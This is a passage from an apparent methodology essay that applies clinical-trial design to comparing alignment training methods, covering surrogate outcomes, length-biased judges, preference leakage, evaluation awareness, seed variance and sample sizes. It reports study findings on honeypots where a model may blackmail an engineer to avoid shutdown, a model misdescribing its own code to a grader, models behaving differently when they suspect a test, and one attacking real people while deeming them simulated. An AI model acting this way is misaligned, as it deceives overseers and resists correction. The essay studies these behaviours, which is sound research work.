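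Psychiatric researchers have taken the same approach. Leucht, Crippa and colleagues (2018), in *Dose-Response Meta-Analysis to Identify the Optimum and Equivalent Doses of Antipsychotic Drugs*, fitted a curve to each drug's fixed-dose trials and estimated the dose that gives 95% of the greatest effect. The 95% dose would be a good summary for training methods too, because curves are often nearly flat around the peak. In the example with $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, best-of-$n$ reaches 95% of its peak at a KL divergence of 2.4, compared with 4 at the peak. Two methods with equal peaks could need very different amounts of drift to reach 95% of that peak.

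Comparing methods at several doses requires more training than comparing them at one. Saving models at intervals gives many points from a single run, as Tang's team did, but those points can be misleading. Wen's team found that the ranking of optimizers changed late in training as the learning rate fell towards zero, so a model saved halfway through a run is not the same as one from a run designed to be half as long. It is safer to use the saved models to find the interesting range of doses and then do complete runs there. The peak also needs another run with a new seed, because the highest of many points is partly luck, as is the highest of 27 tuning runs.

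A team that can test only three doses of each method should space them widely. If the middle dose scores highest, the peak probably lies between the other two. If the score is still rising at the strongest dose, the team has not found the method's best result and should not report that the method lost.

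## Outcome measures and blinding

The height of a dose-response curve depends on the outcome measured, and changing the measure can reverse the ranking of two methods, as it did for PPO and DPO on truthfulness in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*.

### Kinds of outcome

A trial's *primary outcome* is the one measurement that decides the result, and trialists should choose it in advance. *Secondary outcomes* are the other planned measurements, which help explain the result but don't replace it. An *adverse effect* is a harm that the treatment causes. A *surrogate outcome* is a convenient measurement used in place of the one that matters. For example, blood pressure is a surrogate for strokes and heart attacks. Patients lower it to avoid them, but counting them takes years and thousands of patients.

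A surrogate outcome is misleading when a treatment improves it without improving the real outcome. In the 1980s, many doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with more of these beats were more likely to die. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial found that two of the drugs increased deaths even though they suppressed the irregular beats.

The usual measurements in trials of alignment training methods have similar weaknesses.

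| Measurement | Usual role | How a method can score well without being better |
|---|---|---|
| Reward score | Surrogate | Exploiting the reward model's mistakes |
| Win rate by a judge model | Surrogate, often treated as primary | Writing longer answers, or in a style the judge favours |
| Benchmark accuracy | Secondary; a fall is an adverse effect | Training on questions like those in the test |
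| Harmful compliance | Primary in a safety trial | Refusing everything |
| Needless refusal | Adverse effect of safety training | Agreeing to everything |
| Behaviour in new situations | Closest to what matters | Recognising the test |

Harmful compliance is how often a model helps with a request it should refuse, and needless refusal is how often it turns down a request that is fine. A trial needs to measure both, because a model that refuses everything has a perfect harmful compliance rate of zero.

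### Reward models that scored well and trained badly

Gao's team showed that a model can keep gaining reward while its true quality falls. A benchmark for reward models is an even more indirect surrogate for that quality, because it tests the reward model rather than the language model trained with it. RewardBench, the first of these benchmarks, gives a reward model pairs of answers and counts how often it scores the better one higher. Researchers hope that training with a reward model that does well on this test will produce a good language model.

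Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, tested nine popular reward models that did well on RewardBench. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to generate 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. The answer each reward model scored highest became the winner of a pair, and the loser came from a randomly chosen rank that was the same for all nine. They then trained nine copies of Llama with DPO and put them on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes without knowing which model was which.

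The best copy scored 38 points above the starting model on the Arena's scale, so users would prefer it to the starting model about 55% of the time. Four of the nine copies scored slightly below the starting model, though within the margin of error. The largest reward model, with 340 billion parameters, produced the lowest-scoring copy. Across the nine, reward models with higher RewardBench scores tended to produce copies with lower Arena scores.

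RewardBench may still be useful for separating good reward models from bad ones. All nine models were near the top, and such a test may fail to rank good models against each other. With only nine models, the negative correlation could also be partly due to chance.

Frick and colleagues built a newer benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), from 16,038 human votes and a set of problems with checkable answers. Its best measures correlated at 0.77 with the Arena scores. The best predictor was simple accuracy, or how often the reward model agreed with a human about which of two responses was better. How well a reward model ranked 20 language models overall predicted almost nothing. A reward model's results in its weakest categories also predicted more than its average results, perhaps because training exploits any weak spot.

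PPE is an improvement, but the evidence for it is weak. With nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.22 to 0.95, and the researchers used the same nine models to identify the best measures. The votes in PPE also came from Chatbot Arena, so the benchmark and the outcome may both reflect the same visitors' tastes. The experiment covered only one starting model and one training method. Frick and colleagues warn that PPO may need different qualities in a reward model, so a trial of PPO against DPO can't assume that PPE predicts equally well for both arms.

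### How longer answers win

Many trials use a judge model's win rate as their main outcome, and judge models tend to prefer longer answers. Suppose a judge's hidden score is an answer's quality plus 0.5 for each unit of extra length. Method A raises quality by 0.3 and doesn't change length, while method B raises quality by 0.1 and makes answers one unit longer. A's score rises by 0.3 and B's by 0.6, so by the Bradley–Terry formula the judge prefers B 57% of the time. A judge that ignored length would prefer A 55% of the time.

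*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much verbosity affects win rates on AlpacaEval. The benchmark uses a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo to compare a model's responses to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against itself is 50%, but it fell to 22.9% when the model was told to be as concise as possible and rose to 64.3% when it was told to give as much detail as possible.

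To correct for this, they fitted a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \varphi\,\tanh\!\Big(\frac{\Delta L}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $m$ is the tested model and $b$ is the rival. The $\theta$ terms represent general quality. $\Delta L$ is how much longer the tested model's answer is than the rival's, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\varphi$ measures how strongly length affects the judge in this comparison. The tanh function flattens at −1 and 1, so each further increase in length counts for less. The last term adjusts for instructions on which the rival is unusually strong or weak.

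After fitting, the researchers set the length term to zero and recalculated the win rate to estimate what the judge would have preferred if both answers had been equally long. Suppose the quality gap is −0.4, $\varphi$ is 1, and the tested model's answers are one standard deviation longer, which makes the length term 0.76. If we ignore the instruction term, the win rate is σ(−0.4 + 0.76), or 59%, before the correction and σ(−0.4), or 40%, after it, so the tested model goes from winning to losing.

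On real models, the correction narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It worked less well for Claude 2.1. Asking that model for detail raised its score by 8.7 points without the correction and by 5.0 points with it. The correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's rose from 0.94 to 0.98, though the evidence for this improvement was only suggestive (p = 0.07). Open models trained with RLHF fell the most places in the ranking, as one would expect if their developers had been optimising for a judge that favours long answers.

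Some answers are longer because they contain something useful, and the regression that corrects for length can't fully separate that benefit from padding. It also doesn't correct for other biases, such as a preference for lists. A trial should therefore report win rates with and without the correction, along with the average length of each arm's answers. In the dialogue test by Ahmadian's team, for example, a judge with a length bias would have favoured DPO's longer answers, so RLOO's real lead may have been larger than it looked.

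### Judges related to the training data

A judge may also favour a model because of where its training data came from. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied cases where the model that generates the training data (the generator) is related to the judge. The two may be the same model, one may have learned from the other, or they may belong to the same family, such as two sizes of GPT. The trained model picks up the generator's wording and formatting, and the judge rewards these whether or not they improve an answer.

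The team gave 30,000 prompts to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and used each one's answers for SFT on separate copies of Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 14B. Each teacher then judged contests between the resulting students. The preference leakage score measures how much better each student does with its own teacher as judge than with the other student's teacher. For student $i$ the calculation is

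$$\frac{W_{ii} - \bar W_i}{\bar W_i}, \qquad \bar W_i = \frac{W_{ii} + W_{ij}}{2}$$

where $W_{ii}$ is its win rate according to its own teacher and $W_{ij}$ its win rate according to the other teacher. The leakage score is the average of this quantity over the two students.

| Teachers and judges | Mistral 7B students (%) | Qwen 2.5 14B students (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 | 23.6 | 27.9 |
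| Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 | 16.4 | 21.9 |
| GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 | −0.1 | 1.7 |

If the students are equally good, a score of 27.9% means that each student wins about 64% of comparisons when its own teacher is the judge and about 36% when the other teacher is. This difference is far larger than most gaps between alignment training methods.

The last row doesn't show that GPT-4o or Llama 3.3 is a neutral judge of models trained on the other's data, because the score detects only disagreement between judges. If the two judges share preferences, both could favour both students and the score would still be zero. Leakage also grew with the share of training data that came from the related model, and it was worst for the smallest students.

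In a trial of two methods, leakage matters most when the arms learn from different teachers. If they share a teacher and absorb its style equally, the inflation in their scores largely cancels. But SFT copies the teacher's wording directly, whereas PPO trains on the model's own answers, so the arms may absorb different amounts of style even from the same data. Experimenters can check whether this affects the result by repeating the comparison with judges from several model families, since a winner that changes with the judge doesn't show which method is better.

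### Training on cases like the test

Even an accurate measurement can become a poor surrogate if one arm trains on cases that resemble the test. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. This Anthropic study tested models on *honeypots*, fictional scenarios that tempt a model to misbehave. In one, an AI system learns that its operators are about to shut it down and has the chance to blackmail an engineer. The main outcome was how often the model misbehaved, averaged over blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime.

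Researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 further supervised fine-tuning on several datasets. One had about 10,000 new honeypot scenarios like those in the test, with answers in which the model resisted the temptation. For another, they generated the answers with extra instructions that encouraged ethical reasoning, then removed those instructions before training. In a third, which had no honeypots, a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives thoughtful advice.

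| Training data | Size (tokens) | Misbehaviour on honeypots (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22 |
| Scenarios like the test | 30 million | 15 |
| Scenarios like the test, with ethical reasoning | about 30 million | about 3 |
| Larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1 |
| Advice on users' dilemmas | 3 million | about 1 |

The last two sets are tied on this outcome, but they differed on a separate automated audit that covered a much wider range of behaviour. The model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, whereas training on scenarios like the test did not reduce misalignment on the held-out audits. A released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, showed a similar pattern. It had been trained on artificial honeypots and almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training.

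The team also trained a model on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about AI systems acting well. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't specifically about blackmail. (The 65% is for blackmail alone, so it isn't comparable with the 22% average in the table.) In further experiments with a smaller model, the benefit of the constitution documents persisted after later reinforcement learning.

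The experiment only partly supports the idea that advice data generalises better because it is less like the test, since the answers differed as well as the situations. Claude had rewritten every answer in the advice set to fit the constitution more closely. Without this rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, much worse than training on honeypots with good reasoning. A cleaner trial would rewrite the answers to both kinds of situation in the same way and compare the trained models on the audit.

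A trial needs at least one test that nobody has used to train any arm or to choose settings or data. That test should also differ in kind from the training data, because new honeypots would not have shown the difference between these two arms.

### Blinding the judge and the analyst

To blind a judge, experimenters hide which arm wrote each answer and randomise the order, as Rafailov's team did. Hiding the arms' names was also useful in Frick's experiment, because four of the nine authors on that paper had built the two reward models that finished first and second.

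Judges can still be biased by the text itself when names are hidden. A judge can favour an answer because it is longer, and a related judge model can favour a familiar style without identifying its source. Li and colleagues found that judge models preferred answers from their own student models, even though they were poor at recognising them.

The analyst also makes choices that can favour one arm, such as whether to exclude a collapsed run or overrule a grader that seems mistaken. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a near miss. In a test of whether models cheat on tasks, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had almost no recorded cheating in most environments. After skimming the few runs the grader flagged, peralice suspected that the grader was faulty, because the model's account of its work sounded honest. A closer look showed that the model had misdescribed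 the numbers in its code.

To blind the analyst, a colleague can replace the names of the arms with random letters and keep the key until the analysis is final. The analyst then decides about exclusions and grading errors without knowing which arm will benefit. This can keep a model's reputation from influencing the analyst's first reading of its runs, but the model's own persuasive account of those runs can still influence it.

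### Models that recognise a test

A language model may work out that it is being tested and behave differently as a result. Blinding in drug trials does not address this problem, because it only hides which treatment patients receive, and they know they are in a trial.

Recent models often consider that they might be in an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make oversight possible are weakening. In one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. A Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives the same figure and adds that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that an evaluator was reading it.

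A model can consider that a situation may be a test without acting on that possibility. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety evaluations and in similar decisions during real use. All six did worse in the evaluations, though one might expect models to behave better when they suspect a test. Telling a model that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's true objective improved its results substantially, and telling it a false objective made them worse.

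The direction of the effect therefore depends on how a model interprets the test's purpose. *The Evaluative Other*, an essay by Gravity7, contrasts two studies that fit this explanation. OpenAI and Apollo Research found in 2025 that a model's reasoning about being evaluated reduced its covert misbehaviour. Researchers at Google DeepMind later found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it interpreted a scenario as a puzzle, in one case reasoning that blackmail was the intended solution.

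### When recognition biases a comparison

Suppose that an arm misbehaves at rate $p$ when it doesn't recognise the test, that it recognises the test in a fraction $a$ of cases, and that recognition changes its misbehaviour rate by $s$. The measured rate is then $p + a s$, and the measured difference between arms A and B is

$$(p_A - p_B) + (a_A s_A - a_B s_B)$$

The second bracket is the bias, which is zero if the models in both arms recognise the test equally often and respond in the same way when they do. The difference between the arms' measured rates is then correct, even though each rate is wrong. A trial can therefore identify the better method and still badly underestimate how often both models will misbehave in use.

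Announcing a test can exaggerate one arm's advantage if the arms respond to the announcement differently. peralice tested this by adding a line to the start of a honeypot prompt saying it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The line therefore doubled the gap between the models, from 23 points to 46. peralice calls the work tentative, and it compares two released models rather than two arms from one starting model.

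Test recognition can also hide a real difference between the arms. If it cuts misbehaviour by 90% in both, rates of 20% and 10% become 2% and 1%. One arm still misbehaves twice as often, but detecting a one-point gap takes far more test prompts than detecting a ten-point gap.

It is less clear whether alignment training methods change how often a model recognises tests. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, counted how often versions of Olmo 3 wrote something that gave at least a weak sign of recognising a test. For the 32B model, the rate was 0.9% after pretraining, 3.4% after SFT, 3.8% after DPO and 6.1% after training for longer reasoning. For the 7B model, the rates at the same stages were 0.5%, 3.7%, 2.5% and 3.2%. SFT raised the rate in both models, but DPO raised it slightly in the 32B model and lowered it in the 7B model. Each stage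 started from the previous one, so these results don't show how two methods would compare if both started from the same SFT model.

Counting how often models mention a test also misses a lot. Heidari and colleagues found that all six models in their study had internal activity that partly distinguished test prompts from ordinary conversations, but this signal was barely related to whether the model mentioned a test. Written reasoning may become even less informative. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without writing out any steps, including some that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, compared with a limit of about six minutes for earlier models.

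It is better to measure directly how test recognition affects behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that Anthropic had found signs that test recognition shaped Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models, but had published little about how much the model's behaviour changed or in which direction. In a trial, experimenters can run each arm with and without a line announcing the test, then subtract one arm's change from the other's. For the two Fable models, the changes are −27 and −4 points, so the announcement favoured Fable 5.2 by 23 points. Given the results of Hsu and Arnesen, a further version should state what the test is for. If the changes are about the same in both arms, test recognition is unlikely to explain which arm won.

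Experimenters can also make tests harder to recognise, up to a point. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) distinguishes clues in the test environment, which better design can remove, from clues in the task itself. A model given a high-stakes task unlike anything in its normal use has good reason to suspect a test, however realistic the details.

Discarding every run in which the model mentions being tested can create a new bias, because training may affect which runs contain such remarks. If models in one arm mention tests mainly when they are about to misbehave, and models in the other mention them at random, discarding those runs makes the first arm look safer than it is. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026) gives another reason to keep them. During a security evaluation, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people outside the test,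 and in later reconstructions it often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. The investigators recommend counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model believes that nothing is real.

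## How many training runs a verdict needs

A trial can produce the wrong winner by chance even with a strong comparator, fair doses and a blinded judge. Repeating it with more prompts, seeds or starting models reduces that risk, but each addresses a different source of random error.

### Prompts, seeds and starting models

Suppose a team trains one model with method A and one with method B, then tests both on GSM8K, a set of 1,319 grade-school math problems. If each model gets about half of them right, the choice of problems gives each score a standard error (its typical error from chance) of 1.4 points. Both models answer the same problems, so only the problems that exactly one of them gets right affect the difference between their scores. If these make up 20% of the set, the standard error of the difference is √(0.2/1319), or 1.2 points. Ten times as many problems would cut it to 0.4 points.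 The team could then be fairly sure which of the two trained models is better at such problems, but it still wouldn't know which method is better.

Repeating training with new seeds supports a claim about the method on one starting model and one dataset. A claim that method A is better in general requires testing on several starting models and datasets.

In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) measured how much the pretraining dataset, the pretraining run and the alignment seed each contribute to a safety outcome. They pretrained three models on each of 25 datasets, then ran the same alignment training on each model with two different seeds, producing 150 models with a billion parameters each. They recorded how often each model failed to refuse harmful requests wrapped in jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training).

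| Source of variation | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|
| Pretraining dataset | 3.5 |
| Pretraining run | 2.7 |
| Seed of alignment training | 2.1 |
| Random sampling of answers | 0.15 |

With $B$ starting models from one dataset and $P$ seeds on each, the average has a standard error of $\sqrt{2.7^2/B + 2.1^2/(BP)}$. Four seeds on one starting model give a standard error of 2.9 points, while one seed on each of two starting models gives 2.4. The second design needs half as many alignment runs and is probably more precise, though the two estimates have overlapping intervals. With a single starting model, the standard error stays above 2.7 points no matter how many seeds are used.

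Some of this variation cancels when two methods share their starting models, because a model that is easy to jailbreak tends to be so in both arms. What remains is the variation in the *difference* between the methods from one starting model to another. If that has a standard deviation τ, scores vary between seeds by σ, and each arm gets $n$ runs on each of $m$ starting models, then

$$\mathrm{SE}^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{m} + \frac{2\sigma^2}{mn}$$

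With τ at 3 points, σ at 2 and 12 runs per arm, the standard error is 3.1 points if every run uses the same starting model, 1.7 if four models get three runs each, and 1.2 if twelve models get one run each. A team that cares about only one starting model can ignore τ and use that model for every run, as long as it names the model in its conclusion.

### A sample-size formula for two arms

For a single starting model, the difference between two averages of $n$ runs has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. Under the usual 5% threshold, an observed difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. A true difference of exactly that size would pass only half the time. For it to pass 80% of the time (a *power* of 80%), it must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. If δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, then $\delta = (1.96 + 0.84)\,\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, which gives

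$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx 15.7\,\Big(\frac{\sigma}{\delta}\Big)^2$$

With σ at 2 points, each arm needs 4 runs to detect a 4-point difference, 16 to detect a 2-point difference and 63 to detect a 1-point difference. The first figure should be 6, because a team with so few runs also has to estimate σ from them.

The estimate of σ is often the weak part of this calculation. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), a study of speech models, uses the calculation to get 94 seeds per configuration for one measure of unfairness between accents. It bases σ on six runs and warns that its figures are accurate only to an order of magnitude. That warning is justified, because six runs leave a 95% interval for σ from 0.62 to 2.45 times the estimate, so the true requirement could be anywhere from 37 to about 570 seeds.

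A σ estimated for one outcome also can't be used for another. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes fine-tuning a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek. Its results varied more between seeds than with any change of data or recipe, but the model's written reasoning was entirely in Greek under all three seeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning on language models, accepts a single seed for a measurement such as a speed-up, where repeated batches show how large the error can be, but not for a 2-point gain in accuracy.

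### Twenty variants of DPO and four sizes of model

The most ambitious attempt to apply this kind of statistics to alignment methods is *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026), which used about 240 training runs. One part compared eight methods on Qwen 2.5 models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, though not every method was tested at every size. The models trained on GSM8K's training set, with preference pairs made from their own answers. Another part tested 20 variants of DPO, including DPO itself, on the 1.5B model with five seeds each. All the methods shared one codebase, which removes a common source of accidental differences.

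The table gives the percentage of GSM8K test problems solved. SGRPO is a version of GRPO.

| Training | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | – | 81.4 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 |
| SGRPO | 32.5 | 58.0 | – | – |

SimPO was the worst of these methods at the three smaller sizes and the best at 7B. None of the other 19 variants was significantly better than DPO, and SimPO was significantly worse, by 11.5 points. On other tasks, the methods scored almost the same. At 1.5B, the best and worst of five methods were 19.3 points apart on GSM8K but only 0.54 points apart on MATH, a harder set of 5,000 problems. On the average of three general reasoning tests, all six trained models were within 0.47 points of each other.

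Li concludes that changes to the loss function make a difference of about one point, far less than model size or the choice between imitation, preference training and reinforcement learning.

The reversal at 7B depends partly on how answers are scored. The main scores require answers in a set format, which is why the untrained 3B model scores only 10.7%. Under a looser rule that accepts other formats, it scores 62.9%. At 7B, the looser rule puts DPO first with 85.0% and SimPO fourth of five with 81.0%, just ahead of SFT, so SimPO's lead in the main scores came mainly from presenting its answers in the required format. The reversal between SFT and DPO is more reliable because it appears under both rules. In the main scores, SFT led DPO by about 5 points at 1.5B and trailed it by 7 at 7B.

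The programming results of Xu's team and the mathematics results of Gorbatovski's team also changed with model size. A ranking from a small model is therefore weak evidence of how the methods would rank on a large one, no matter how many seeds were used.

### What five runs per arm could detect

Testing 19 variants against DPO creates many chances for a false alarm. If none really differed from DPO and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one result below the 5% threshold would be $1 - 0.95^{19}$, or 62%. Li used the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.05/19 = 0.0026. This keeps the chance of any false alarm below 5%, but a true difference has to be larger to pass.

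Li states that five seeds per variant give 80% power to detect effects of at least 1.0 points, or 0.8 standard deviations. These two figures don't agree, since DPO's standard deviation in this experiment was 2.27 points and 0.8 of that is 1.8 points. Both are also far smaller than the smallest effect that five seeds per variant can detect with 80% power.

With five runs per arm and a threshold of 0.0026, an observed difference must exceed 4.3 standard errors to pass. The figure would be 3.0 if σ were known, but ten runs give only a rough estimate of it. For 80% power, the true difference must be about 5.4 standard errors. One standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/5}$, or 0.63σ, so the smallest reliably detectable difference is about 3.4 standard deviations. At DPO's spread, that is 7 to 8 points. A true effect of 0.8 standard deviations would have passed about 2% of the time.

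ORPO had the highest average, 53.9% against DPO's 49.8%, a lead of 4.12 points with an uncorrected p-value of 0.013. Given the spread of DPO's scores, a lead had to be about 6.2 points to pass the corrected threshold, so ORPO's was too small. ORPO's scores varied much less than DPO's, but accounting for that still leaves the required lead at about 6 points. The uncorrected 95% interval for ORPO's lead runs from 1.3 to 6.9 points, so the results do not show that the gain is negligible.

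Comparing the methods as a group makes better use of the same data. If DPO and its variants were all equally good, their five-run averages would differ only through seed noise. After excluding SimPO and AlphaPO, the two that did worst, the remaining 18 had a typical within-variant spread of 2.4 points, so seed noise alone should have given their averages a standard deviation of about 1.1. The actual standard deviation was 2.4. The ratio of the two variances is 5.1, and chance would produce a ratio above 3 less than once in a thousand experiments. The variants therefore probably differ, typically by about 2 points, but five runs each are too few to show which ones beat DPO.

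Detecting smaller differences would not have cost much with the 1.5B model. A DPO run took about 20 minutes on one H100 processor, which Li prices at roughly $3 an hour. Detecting a one-point difference between DPO and a single chosen rival would take about 82 runs of each method, or some 55 processor-hours in total, not counting the time to test the models. At 7B, each DPO run took six hours, so the same precision would cost about 18 times as much.

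A plan that takes less compute is to treat the 20-variant sweep as a screening round, pick the most promising variant, and train it and DPO again with fresh seeds. This second round makes only one comparison, so it needs no correction for multiple comparisons. ORPO's true lead is probably less than 4 points, since the best of 19 results is usually partly due to luck. Planning for a 2.5-point lead would take about 14 runs per arm.

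### Seeds that changed nothing

Li also found a fault in the training code. Li's code never passed the seed to DistributedSampler, the component of the PyTorch software library that orders the training examples, so the component always used its default seed of 0. As a result, for SFT and for each preference method, runs with different seeds were identical. DPO at 1.5B, for example, scored exactly 51.18% with all three seeds.

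Such exact ties suggest that the runs may not be independent. If scores vary by 2 points between seeds, two independent runs would solve the same number of GSM8K problems only about 1% of the time. Comparing the training losses is an even easier check, since those of independent runs should differ soon after the start.

After fixing the code, Li retrained five methods at 1.5B with three seeds each. The methods ranked in the same order as before, but DPO's new scores were 49.6%, 49.4% and 48.2%, all below its original score. SimPO's score fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. At 3B, two DPO runs with the fixed code scored 16.5% and 12.4%.

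The repair did not extend to the 7B results, where Li reports two seeds per method with no variation, so each score is effectively one run counted twice. Two single runs need to differ by about 2.8σ to stand out from seed noise, which is 5.5 points if σ is 2. SimPO's 9.4-point lead over SFT exceeds that threshold, but its 2.0-point lead over DPO doesn't.

The 20-variant sweep is harder to interpret. Twelve of the variants had exactly the same final loss in all five runs, which suggests that their seeds had no effect on training either. Yet every variant's accuracy varied, with a standard deviation of at least 0.6 points, and the paper does not make clear where this variation came from. If it came from the testing and not the training, neither Li's p-values nor the variance ratio above reflects how results would vary across new training runs. DPO's spread may also be smaller than 2.27 points.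 The three repaired runs have a standard deviation of 0.75 points. With that spread, five runs per arm could detect a difference of about 2.5 points, but still not one of 1.0.

### Did SimPO lose because of its settings?

The one significant result in the sweep could be due to a low β for SimPO, a possibility that more seeds would not rule out. Li says that the variants ran at their published default settings, but SimPO ran with β at 0.1. *SimPO* (2024), which introduced the method, searched only 2.0 and 2.5. Others have mostly tried values near or above that range. *Pre-DPO* (2025) searched the same two values, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, tried 2 to 10, and *Dr. SoW* (2024) tried 10 to 18. The lowest recommendation, in *A Practical Analysis of Human Alignment with *PO* (2024), is 1.0 to 1.5, at least ten times Li's value.

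Because SimPO averages over tokens, DPO's usual 0.1 is a very low dose for it. Its loss is

$$-\log\sigma(\beta g - \gamma)$$

where $g$ is the gap between the two answers' average log-probabilities per token and γ is the margin. The push on a pair weakens as $g$ grows, and falls to half its maximum when $g = \gamma/\beta$. With the settings that SimPO's inventors chose, this happens at a gap between 0.12 and 0.8. Li's γ of 0.5 and β of 0.1 put it at 5, where a typical token of the winning answer would have to be about 150 times as probable as one of the losing answer. Practically no pair would ever count as learned. Training would keep driving all the pairs apart, and SimPO has no reference model to hold it back. *ξ-DPO* (2026) describes the same role for β, as a filter on pairs that are already well separated, and gives it as a reason why SimPO's results are so sensitive to this setting.

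With more common settings, SimPO comes much closer to DPO. Geng and colleagues trained an 8B model with each method and found that SimPO scored one point lower on average across 11 benchmarks and 1.6 points lower on GSM8K.

There are two reasons for caution. First, SimPO may have a real weakness in arithmetic. Its inventors found it 5 and 7 points behind DPO on GSM8K in two of their four setups, and less than a point ahead in the other two. Second, SimPO came first at 7B with the same β of 0.1. Li trained that model with LoRA, which updates a small set of added parameters and might limit the damage, but at 3B SimPO scored 6.9% with both LoRA and full training.

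β probably explains a good part of the 11.5-point deficit, but finding out how much would require running SimPO at β = 2 on the same model. Five such runs would take a little over an hour. Until those are done, the result is sound evidence against SimPO at β = 0.1 but weak evidence against SimPO in general. Li's p-value, which was below 0.0001, rules out luck with the seeds but not a poor choice of settings.

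### No significant difference is not equality

The other 18 comparisons with DPO found no significant difference, which could mean either that the methods are equal or that there were too few runs to tell them apart. The hinge variant, for example, averaged only 0.11 points above DPO, with a p-value of 0.94, but the 90% interval for the difference runs from −2.7 to +2.9 points.

Medical researchers handle this with *equivalence trials*. Before seeing any results, they choose a margin Δ, the largest difference that would not matter in practice. They then test separately whether the true difference is above −Δ and whether it is below +Δ. At the usual 5% level, both tests pass if the whole 90% confidence interval lies between −Δ and +Δ. With a margin of 2 points, the hinge variant fails. Li ran no test of this kind, so the sweep does not show that any variant is as good as DPO.

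Showing that two methods are equivalent takes slightly more runs than detecting a difference of the same size. If the methods are truly equal, showing equivalence within a margin $\Delta$ with 80% power takes about $17.1\,(\sigma/\Delta)^2$ runs per arm. With DPO's spread of $\sigma = 2.27$ points, a margin of 2 points takes roughly 22 runs per arm, and a margin of 1 point takes 88.

A *non-inferiority trial* tests only whether the new treatment is no more than Δ worse than the old one. It suits a treatment with another advantage, such as a lower price. REINFORCE would be a good candidate because it keeps one fewer model in memory than PPO. In Li's data, KTO averaged 0.7 points above DPO, with a 90% interval from −1.9 to +3.3. With a margin of 2 points, this would show that KTO is non-inferior to DPO but not that the two are equivalent, because KTO might be more than 2 points better. This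 is only an illustration, since a margin chosen after seeing the interval can't establish non-inferiority. A stricter trial would also use a 95% interval, as drug regulators usually expect.

The margin has to be small compared with the old treatment's effect. If an old drug lowers blood pressure by 12 points more than placebo, a margin of 12 would let an inert pill qualify as non-inferior. For the same reason, treatment must have an effect in the trial. On Li's three general reasoning tests, the untrained 1.5B model averaged 59.3% and the trained ones 59.0% to 59.5%. The methods look almost identical there because none of them changed the score much. The models had trained only on grade-school mathematics, so these results are weak evidence about whether the methods would teach general reasoning equally well.

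### How judge errors shrink a difference

GSM8K has answers that a program can check. When a judge model picks the winner, its mistakes make a real difference harder to see. Let θ be the share of prompts on which people would prefer method A. Suppose the judge agrees with a preference for A with probability $q_1$, and with a preference for B with probability $q_0$. It then chooses A at the rate

$$p = \theta q_1 + (1-\theta)(1-q_0)$$

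*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) derives this formula for right and wrong answers and notes that it holds for win rates as well. If the judge is right 70% of the time in both directions, a true win rate of 60% becomes 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3, or 54%. In general, a judge with accuracy $q$ gives

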